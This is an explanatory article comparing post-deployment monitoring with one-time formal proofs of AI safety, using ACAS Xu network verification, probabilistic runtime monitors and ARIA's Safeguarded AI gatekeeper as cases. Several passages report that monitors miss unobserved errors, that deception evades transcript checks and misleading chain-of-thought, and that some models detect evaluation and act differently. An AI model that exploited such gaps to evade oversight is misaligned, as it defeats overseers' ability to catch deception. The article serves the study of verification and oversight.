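# Verifying AI safety after deployment: monitoring and simulation compared with one-time proofs of alignment

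## What a proof before release and a check during operation each claim

In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets its requirements. For artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the disputed requirements are mostly about safety. A driverless car has to avoid people, and a software agent with access to a company's bank account must not make a payment until somebody approves it. Developers can try to verify such requirements once, before release, with a mathematical proof or a round of tests. They can also keep checking after release, by comparing the system's recorded behaviour with its requirements and running the system in simulations built from those records. The choice is harder for AI than for older software because a modern AI system learns most of its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and its makers often find out what it will do by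 running it.

### Terms

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment of the system's operation. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give one for a car's automatic emergency brake. Let S be the set of situations that the engineers know to be safe, and let EB be the braking function, which takes the car from one situation to the next. The invariant is

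EB(S) ⊆ S

or, in words, braking that starts in S ends in S. If EB stands for one step of the controller, a proof about that one step covers a manoeuvre of any length, because a car that starts inside S never meets a step that takes it out.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification for every input the model allows. The proof assumes a world model, which is a formal description of the system's surroundings. In model checking, a common automatic form of verification, a program searches all the model's behaviours and returns a counterexample if one breaks the specification.

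The other terms apply to systems already running. Telemetry is the data that operators record from such a system, including conversations, tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software), sensor readings, and sometimes the activity inside the model. A trace is the time-ordered record of events in one run. A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports or blocks violations of a specification.

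Simulation means running a system in an artificial copy of its working conditions, and it is used both before and after release. Much of the published evidence about AI agents comes from simulation. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating systems that act over many steps, of which 175 used a simulated environment and 54 a real one.

### The two claims

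A proof supports this claim: for every input that the model of the system allows, the specification holds.

A monitor supports this one: on the trace so far, the monitor has detected no breach.

The proof covers runs that nobody has carried out yet, which no amount of observation can do. Its weak point is the phrase "that the model allows". If the real surroundings contain something the world model lacks, the theorem remains true and the system may still fail. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the main statement of the case for proving AI systems safe, put a number on this dependence. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system proved safe relative to that model then stays safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An error rate of one in a thousand per step looks small, but over a thousand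 steps the bound falls to about 37 per cent. (It is a lower bound. A mistaken model need not lead to harm.)

A proof also doesn't establish that the specification captures what people wanted. Rueß and Burton point out that current safety certification requires correct and complete specifications before operation begins. They argue that AI systems in open environments cannot meet this requirement, since nobody can write down the right behaviour for unforeseen conditions. Bollig (2026) observes in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on the theory of monitoring, that a failed proof does not always point to a real danger, because the model may include behaviour that could never happen in reality.

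A monitor needs no model of the system, so it can be used on a system whose workings nobody understands, but it covers only one run, up to the present. Bollig gives the monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For an invariant, one violation is enough for "false". Without a violation, the verdict usually stays "inconclusive" however long the run lasts, because the next event could be a violation. Requirements that something good will eventually happen are harder to judge. If every complaint must eventually get an answer, an unanswered complaint might still get one tomorrow, so *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) places such requirements outside what a finite trace can properly decide.

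A further limit, probably the more serious one for AI, is that a monitor observes only some of what happens. Bollig describes a system in which an error occurs during a step that looks normal from outside, and everything afterwards looks normal too, so an observer never learns of the error, however long they watch. In another of his examples, the error always produces a visible signal eventually, but the system may run normally for any length of time first, so nobody can say by when the observer will find out. Detecting no breach is therefore good evidence that none occurred only if a breach would have shown up in the record soon enough to matter.

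### Three invariants, and whether a log could show a breach

An office agent that handles invoices might be under the rule that it makes no payment without a recorded approval. A trace satisfies this rule if every payment comes after an approval of that same payment. Both events are entries in a log, and a short program can check their order, so the log could show a breach, provided it is complete. If the agent paid through a route the operators do not record, the log would show no breach. The rule also requires only that an approval exists, so a manager who approves invoices without reading them satisfies it.

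Whether a driverless car's own log could show that it illegally passed a stopped school bus depends on what the car perceived. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped while the bus displays its signals, as the NTSB (the US National Transportation Safety Board) notes in its investigation of incidents in Austin. The log holds the car's speed and position, along with the software's labels for the objects around it. If the software failed to recognise the bus or its signals, a check that relies on those labels would find no breach. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that in the Austin case the federal road-safety regulator was concerned with cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, that could slow or stop first and then drive past. A record of the car stopping would look like compliance unless it also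 showed that the lights were still flashing when the car moved off. Good Morning America reported that cameras mounted on the school buses recorded the incidents, so the evidence of a breach may come from a record other than the car's own log.

The hardest of the three is a chat model that never deceives its user. A log of conversations contains everything the model wrote, and a checker with access to the facts can pick out false statements. But deception, as usually understood, also requires the speaker to believe something else, and a transcript does not record what a model believes, if it can be said to believe anything. This is a practical case of Bollig's invisible error. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same obstacle for proofs. They write that verifying that a system never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way of extracting its beliefs, which is difficult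 when its internal workings are opaque, and they see similar trouble in verifying that it "never lies".

Researchers have two partial ways to detect deception. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, or measure activity inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes both methods as useful but neither as reliable. It adds that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to produce misleading reasoning. Although a log would settle whether an approval is missing, it might only give grounds for suspecting deception.

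### One-time proof, one-time testing, monitoring

A proof and a test can both be done before release, but they support very different conclusions. A test establishes what the system did on the inputs somebody tried. Any conclusion beyond that assumes that later use will resemble the test. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles in the same operating conditions. That figure may no longer apply if human drivers grow used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

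Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, rely on tests. They measure dangerous capabilities and employ red teams, who try to make the model misbehave. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading developers' published safety frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation and then, once safeguards have been added, an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. These frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike those used in aviation and nuclear power.

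No one has yet produced a proof of alignment, which would show that a model will act as its developers intend in every situation. The same survey finds that mathematical proofs of safety conditions cannot currently scale to large models, that they assume testing conditions match deployment conditions, and that researchers have yet to try them against many types of adversary. Experts disagree considerably about how promising these proofs are. Developers already monitor models but cannot yet prove them aligned, so for now monitoring competes with testing for money and attention.

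*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The report limits the term to the system and the components it directly interacts with, which leaves out measurements of wider effects on society or the economy. The definition still covers much more than runtime monitors. A yearly re-test and a file of incident reports both count. The post-deployment period also begins earlier than many readers would expect, since a model that only its developer's staff use for real work is arguably already in partial working operation.

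### The argument for continuous verification

1. Models, tools and users change after release.
2. Tests before release cover a small part of actual use.
3. Some failures appear only in use.
4. So a judgement of safety made at release has to be renewed from evidence gathered in operation.

Mirto and colleagues apply the argument about change to agents. In classical testing, engineers establish correctness before deployment. But an agent accumulates memory, its developer updates the underlying model, and other companies alter the tools it calls, so the old test results describe a system that has since changed. Only 14 of the 262 papers they reviewed dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

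Rao and colleagues note that pre-release evaluations mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. As an example of how narrow coverage can be, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how putting a harmful request into the past tense got round some models' safety training.

The premise that some failures appear only in use can mean that nobody had thought of the right test (the weak reading) or that no test could have found the failure in advance (the strong reading). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations missed and that it saw during limited internal use of a model. OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on those failures, which supports the weak reading. The strong reading needs more evidence. The weak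 reading is enough for the conclusion if developers will always lack some of the tests they need.

### The argument for prior guarantees

1. Some harms cannot be undone.
2. A monitor may detect a breach too late to prevent the harm.
3. A capable system may behave differently when it is watched.
4. So where a system could cause such harm, the assurance has to exist before the system acts.

The argument draws on the history of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge builders could learn from collapses, but the worry about advanced AI is that some failures would leave nobody able to learn from them.

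A delay in checking matters more for some of the example invariants than for others. A monitor that sits between the office agent and the bank can hold a payment until it has checked for the approval. A monitor on a car has a fraction of a second to react. A monitor that reads transcripts overnight finds the deception after the user has acted on it.

Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently at other times. This is at least as much a problem for tests before release as for monitoring. A monitor that runs continuously leaves no unwatched period for a model to exploit, though it may still miss some behaviour. A valid proof would avoid the problem because it covers every input in its model, whether or not the system is being observed.

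The two conclusions are compatible, because the arguments for them do not show that monitoring is enough or that anyone can supply prior guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues have doubts about testing but still want the world model to be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs. They tell designers to assume distribution shift, meaning that the system will meet situations that differ from those in which its makers tested it. On their account, even a system with a proof needs somebody to check that the proof's assumptions still hold.

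## Aircraft collision avoidance: a proved system and the check that its assumptions still hold

Aircraft collision avoidance shows what checking a proof's assumptions involves, because parts of the system are small enough to prove correct. Large commercial aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which engineers developed after a series of midair collisions. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, uses advice computed in advance. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, and a computer works out which advice best lowers the risk of collision without raising needless alerts.

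ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises which way to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table took more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified avionics had enough memory. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table, which together fit in less than three megabytes.

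Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

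Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two tested points.

### How a verifier proves a property of a network

The ACAS Xu networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once we know which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to reason about.

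A verifier such as Reluplex takes two sets of constraints. One describes the inputs of interest, for example "the intruder is close and straight ahead", and the other describes the forbidden output. The verifier searches for an input that meets the first set and produces the forbidden output. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds.

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. Let the input x lie between −1 and 2, and let

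h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The property is that y never exceeds 1.2, so the verifier searches for an x that makes y greater than 1.2. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, a rough estimate puts y anywhere from −2 to 2. That range includes values above 1.2, so the verifier splits the problem into cases.

- Both ReLUs off: x is at most 0 and y = 0, which is no violation.
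- First on, second off: x lies between 0 and 1 and y = x. A violation would need x above 1.2.
- Both on: x is at least 1 and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. A violation would need x below 0.8.
- First off, second on: x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1, which is impossible.

No case contains a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range. If the limit were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the second case would produce a counterexample, x = 0.95, which anyone could confirm by running the network on that input.

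Two ReLUs give four cases, but the 300 in an ACAS Xu network give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the worst instances. Reluplex avoids most of the splitting in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by treating each ReLU's input and output as separate variables. Their values may temporarily violate the ReLU's rule, and the program repairs these violations one by one. It splits on a ReLU only after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing each variable's range. If the toy network's input were known to be at least 0.5, the first ReLU would always be on and two of the four cases would disappear. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

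Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on one network and some on most of the 45. These are seven of them, with running times converted to hours.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
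| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The 35 counterexamples in the second row were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers reported that this was later judged acceptable, so the property needed correcting. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

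### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which the ACAS Xu properties are now one benchmark among many. That benchmark has 186 problems, and each tool gets 116 seconds per problem.

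The best tools of 2026 rely on bound propagation. They calculate an upper and a lower limit for every unit, layer by layer. The rough estimate above put y between −2 and 2 in much the same way, but these tools use sloping limits, which fit more tightly. They split the problem into cases only where the limits remain too loose. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

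The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. But the properties to be verified for VGGNet-16 are far more modest. There are only 18, and they concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. Most of the other image benchmarks also concern whether the label stays the same after a slight change to one given picture. Even this is hard to guarantee. One classifier, trained specifically to be easy to verify, labelled 84 per cent of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove that the correct label survives tiny changes for only 66 per cent.

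Language models are even further from being verified. One of the contest's benchmarks consists of two transformers (the type of network behind chat models) that classify images. Its proposers limited them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds for GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, but these cover attention in single layers, not the text the model writes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that checking every possible text is infeasible because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. A proof would need some compact description of the permitted inputs, such as a formal grammar.

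*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. A proof from such a tool is still valid, but the tool may return no answer for a true property.

That assumes the verifier has no bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 contest at least once returned a wrong verdict or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. This happened once for α,β-CROWN and 94 times for the fourth-placed tool. When several tools claim a proof and none can refute it, the organisers generally can't tell whether the claim is right, so they include some artificial problems with known answers. In the longer term, they want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks may become more necessary as AI writes more of the verifiers. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over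 two months, though the organisers listed no wrong verdicts for it.

### Where a correct proof can mislead

Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but the computer on an aircraft rounds. In the toy network y peaks at exactly 1, so "y never exceeds 1" is a theorem. With less tidy weights, a program that rounds at every step might return 1.0000001, violating a theorem that holds for the mathematical network. Reluplex, a verifier, also rounds, because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets part of the calculation if the error exceeds a millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the competition, whether a counterexample very close to a boundary is valid can depend on the software that runs the network. Since 2026 the rules have fixed one version of that software,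 so the verdicts are repeatable but still depend on which version was chosen.

These errors are small, and a safety margin would absorb most of them. A larger gap is that each property in the table covers one advisory from one network rather than a whole encounter. In flight, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and the system runs a network again to produce a new advisory, which depends partly on the previous one. A sequence of advisories can therefore end in a collision even if each one satisfies its property.

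This gap matters for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues cite early results suggesting that replacing the table with networks had not compromised safety. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the closed loop, in which the advisories move the aircraft and the new positions produce the next advisories, and found encounters that the networks handle unsafely. In twelve consecutive steps of one such encounter, the system switches among four networks and the advice changes from weak right to strong right. A proof about any one of these networks would not have covered the encounter. The finding concerns an early prototype, so it doesn't count against ACAS X as a whole.

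To prove something about the whole loop, researchers need a model of how aircraft move. Hybrid-systems provers are built for systems that combine discrete decisions, such as "climb now", with continuous motion. Katz and colleagues describe 2015 work by Jeannin and co-workers, who applied hybrid techniques to an ACAS X controller in table form, looking for input regions where collisions cannot occur. Katz and colleagues suggest combining a proof about the networks with a hybrid proof that following the networks' advice avoids a collision.

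A simplified vertical encounter gives an idea of what such a proof contains. Two aircraft fly at the same height and will meet in 20 seconds. One receives the advice to climb, its pilot reacts after d seconds, and it then climbs at 25 feet per second while the other stays level. When they meet, the gap in feet is

25 × (20 − d)

If 100 feet of separation is enough, the climb is safe for every reaction time up to 16 seconds. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds gains 375 feet. Both results depend on the model's assumption that the intruder stays level. If the intruder starts climbing at the same time and rate as the pilot, the gap stays at zero.

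### Checking the model while the system runs

An aircraft can take measurements to test each assumption in that example. A monitor could compare successive readings and check whether the proved model allows the step between them. Suppose the model assumes a reaction within 5 seconds, and after 8 seconds the aircraft is climbing at only 10 feet per second. The monitor reports a mismatch 12 seconds before the aircraft would meet, when a full climb would still gain 300 feet. This warning can come before the separation shrinks because the monitor checks the assumptions behind safety.

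ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, derives such monitors from the verified model, along with a proof that each monitor correctly checks whether the system's behavior fits the model. As long as the observed steps fit, the safety proof applies to the real system.

This kind of check works only if the model rules out some behaviour, and many models only assign probabilities. If a model gives an intruder a 10 per cent chance of turning in any second, it takes a long record, not a single turn, to show that the figure is wrong. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed for such models. "Alignment" in the title refers to the fit between a formal model and the real system, not to human values.

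Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. After the step, a scoring rule compares this forecast with what happened. One such rule, the Brier score, subtracts 1 from the forecast probability of the state that occurred, leaves the other probabilities unchanged, then squares all these numbers and adds them up. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. The rule is "proper", meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

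Take the model that expects the intruder to keep its course with probability 0.9. When the intruder does so, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. When it turns, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. If the model is right, the average should settle near

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18

Now suppose real intruders keep their course only 60 per cent of the time. The average will drift towards

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1.62 = 0.66

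The monitor never learns the true probabilities, so it has to judge from the observed average whether the gap is more than bad luck. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval won't do, because the monitor recalculates after every step and would sooner or later raise a false alarm. Henzinger and colleagues use a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, contain the true expected average at every step of the run. After t steps each interval extends on either side of the observed average by

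ε = (√(2.13·N·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g) / t

where g = 2 ln(π ln N / √6) + ln(2/δ). Here δ is the permitted chance of error and σ is the spread of the scoring rule, 2 for the Brier score. N measures how much the scores have varied: it is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller.

With δ at 5 per cent and an observed average of 0.66, the interval after 100 steps runs from about 0.12 to 1.20. That still includes 0.18, so the model might be right. After 200 steps the interval runs from 0.32 to 1.00, which excludes 0.18, so the monitor can reject the model.

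The score is hard to interpret on its own, because the intruder's behaviour is itself unpredictable and even a model with the correct 60 per cent would average 0.48. Henzinger and colleagues therefore offer a second version that compares two models on the same observations. In such a comparison, the 90 per cent model would do worse in the long run than a 50–50 forecast, which always scores 0.5.

They tested this comparison on eight small probabilistic models from a standard collection, damaging each model and measuring how soon the monitor favored the undamaged original. When they inverted the probabilities, so that likely steps became unlikely, the monitor needed between 29 and 52 observations on average. When they added mild random noise, it needed 71 to 105 observations for five of the models and had reached no decision on the other three after 1,000. The monitor ran quickly, taking about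 a quarter of a millisecond per update on a laptop processor even with a million possible states. But all these systems were synthetic, and the monitor could observe their state completely, which radar and cameras don't allow.

Averaging can also hide an important error. In one of the paper's examples, the model treats a group of states as permanently safe, but in reality a path leads from them to an unsafe state. The model puts the chance of staying safe at 90 per cent, when it is actually zero. A third version of the monitor gives extra weight to steps that leave the supposedly safe group, and in the test it detected the mismatch between model and reality sooner. However, the user has to choose the weights, because the paper has no general method for deriving them from a specification.

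This monitor needs too many observations to be useful within a single encounter. At one observation per second, 200 observations take more than three minutes, and the encounter above is over in 20 seconds. The step-by-step check is useful on that timescale. The monitor is better suited to pooling data from many flights and warning engineers that traffic no longer behaves as they assumed in their model.

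### A simpler controller in reserve

A warning helps only if something can act on it. One established design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complicated controller with a simple one. The complicated controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the system. The simple one performs worse, but engineers can prove it safe. A monitor checks both the system and its surroundings, and switches to the simple controller if a check fails. The emergency brake that Rueß and Burton discuss similarly overrides the driver and may return control once it is safe to do so.

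This design is attractive for AI mainly because it doesn't require proving anything about the complicated controller. Safety depends on the simple controller, the monitor and the timing of the switch, which must happen while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose the backup in the vertical encounter is an automatic climb at 25 feet per second that begins one second after the switch. Gaining 100 feet then takes five seconds, so switching four seconds before the aircraft meet is too late, even if the proof is sound.

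The backup's proof also rests on assumptions, and whatever set off the alarm may have broken those too. If the check failed because the intruder began to climb, a backup proved safe only against level intruders is of little use. Engineers can prove the backup safe under weaker assumptions, but then the system has to switch to it earlier. If the backup has to allow for an intruder climbing at up to 10 feet per second, the switch must come more than eight seconds ahead instead of five. Earlier switches mean more false alarms and more flying under the worse controller. The backup also has to keep the aircraft safe while it is moving, because an aircraft can't brake to a halt as a car can.

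## The Safeguarded AI programme: the attempt to prove advanced AI safe before it acts

The proofs about ACAS Xu use a simple model with two aircraft, a few speeds and angles, and an assumption about how quickly pilots react. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to obtain the same kind of proof for far more capable systems in messier settings, such as a power grid or a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues defined the approach as having three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as modelled.

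Without a world model, a verifier can only prove facts about a system's outputs. It might prove that a grid controller never requests more than 100 megawatts from a power station, but not that the lights stay on, because that depends on the wires, the weather and the customers.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A world model might be a learned simulator that nobody can read (level 1), a causal model that human experts have fully audited (level 3), or a model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics (level 4). Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2 and automated red-teaming at level 4. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the tester knows how much of the space of possible situations remains uncovered. A single system can combine levels, such as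 a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### One decision at the gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to build such systems. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The gatekeeper relies on certificates, which are pieces of evidence for a claim. A simple program can check a certificate even if finding it took an enormous search, so an AI that nobody understands or trusts can do the searching. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof.

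Balancing supply and demand on a power grid is one of the thesis's examples. Suppose an AI controller proposes a plan to relieve a heavily loaded line. The plan is finished when the line has 100 megawatts to spare, and the specification requires the chance of an overload before then to be below 1 in 1,000. In the world model, under this plan, the load each minute rises by 10 megawatts with probability 0.2 and falls by 10 with probability 0.8. The certificate is a formula that gives every state of the line a risk score,

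V = (1/4)ᵏ

where k is the spare capacity in tens of megawatts. When no capacity is left, k is 0 and the score is 1. In any other state, the expected score a minute later is

0.2 × (1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.8 × (1/4)ᵏ⁺¹ = (0.8 + 0.2) × (1/4)ᵏ = (1/4)ᵏ

so the score never rises on average. By a standard theorem, a score that is never negative and never rises on average has a chance of reaching 1 no greater than its starting value. If the line starts with 50 megawatts to spare, the chance of an overload is at most (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, and the gatekeeper lets the plan through. With 40 megawatts to spare the limit is only 1 in 256, so the gatekeeper refuses and a backup controller takes over. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and Dalrymple lists supermartingales among the useful kinds of certificate. The checker needs to confirm only the arithmetic above. How the AI came up with the plan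 or the formula makes no difference.

If the load actually rises with probability 0.3, the certificate is still a valid proof about the model, but the chance of an overload is about 1.4 per cent, fourteen times the permitted level.

The specification in Dalrymple's thesis is subtler than this one because it concerns harm that the AI causes. It limits the probability that someone is harmed when they would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If a storm would have brought the line down anyway, the outage doesn't count against the controller. A controller that never acts would satisfy this requirement, so Dalrymple also calls for a specification of success at the task.

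Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the certified system as it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, and disabling the system if they appear, with a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state. On the grid, a few hours of readings could show the load rising in three minutes out of ten instead of the two the model assumes. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. A shorter period makes the proof easier and improves their bound on model error. At an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe rises from 37 per cent over 1,000 steps to 90 per cent over 100. Over ten such periods in a row, however, it falls back to 37 per cent unless the checks between them find and correct the model's mistakes.

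Dalrymple's thesis goes further and allows the system to include a fast verifier that checks decisions as they come up, which helps when proving every possible case in advance would take exponentially long. This differs considerably from a single proof of alignment before release, because engineers have to keep renewing the guarantee, although it still comes before the action.

### ARIA's change of direction

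According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. In 2024, Dalrymple, its first director, divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to address a doubt he expected.

- Scaffolding was to answer the doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. Researchers would build a language and software with which experts on, say, epidemics could write models and specifications, and a checker for the proofs.
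- Machine learning was to answer the doubt that a provably safe system could compete. A team would train a controller that had proven safety bounds and still outperformed uncertified ones, at least in simulation.
- Applications was to answer the doubt that anyone would use such systems, by getting one into production at a real organisation.

The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple modelled the choice facing countries and companies as a game. In his model, agreeing to follow a safe route to advanced AI would become rational if they believed it would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way. Successful demonstrations were supposed to create that belief.

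The machine-learning area was to receive the largest single award, £18 million for one non-profit body. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then cancelled the second phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general models would acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. He had already judged it more likely than not that he would select nobody. The cancellation therefore did not result from a failure of the proofs, but it removed the strand meant to train a certified controller and show that it could outperform uncertified ones.

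Version 2 of the thesis (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) gives a second reason for the new direction, which is that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal proofs. The other remaining area is applications, starting with cybersecurity. In November, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

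HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent for this work. Its formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attack by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Historically, proofs have taken disproportionately more effort to write as systems get larger, and Ammann is betting that AI will change that.

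The original plan was to prove properties of the AI agent itself, while the new plan is mostly to prove properties of what AI writes. A verified firewall would help against attacks by a misaligned AI, but it wouldn't show whether any particular AI is aligned. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same distinction. It supports AI-written verified software but denies that this is a substitute for work on AI safety. The new thesis keeps part of the older idea, since its possible applications include automated systems made up of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, with a certificate covering the combination. The proof programme also now depends on alignment to some degree. Ammann lists as open questions how much AI agents can help, since that depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable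 through 2030.

As of May 2026, Ammann described the demonstrations as goals for the rest of the programme, which ends in late 2027. The tools area was fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The thesis's reading list includes one mathematical paper from April 2026, by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, whom ARIA funds. It is about how to combine Lyapunov functions for the separate parts of a system into one for the whole. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system settles down instead of running out of control. Engineers would need something like this for a power grid, which is too big to verify in one piece.

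### Whether anyone can write the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs can establish much about the real world. Formal verification deduces its results from a complete set of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, a prover would not have accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Biology is perhaps the worst case, and *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes one proposal as needing "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

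Dalrymple and colleagues reply that our best physical theories appear completely accurate within certain ranges, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. They concede that physics alone can't tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells, so the two sides disagree less about biology than they first appear to.

They also reply, more generally, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where others can challenge them. A model can also include its own uncertainty, so that an unreliable model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is a fair answer to people who prefer testing, where the assumptions usually go unwritten, but it doesn't show that the guarantees would be strong enough to be useful.

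They also answer the objection by arguing that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would be possible only if the world were predictable enough to model. I think this reply shows less than it seems to.

 

The AI might contain an accurate model that people cannot read or audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to general AI. A guarantee must also hold in every situation it covers, whereas a dangerous plan needs to work only once.

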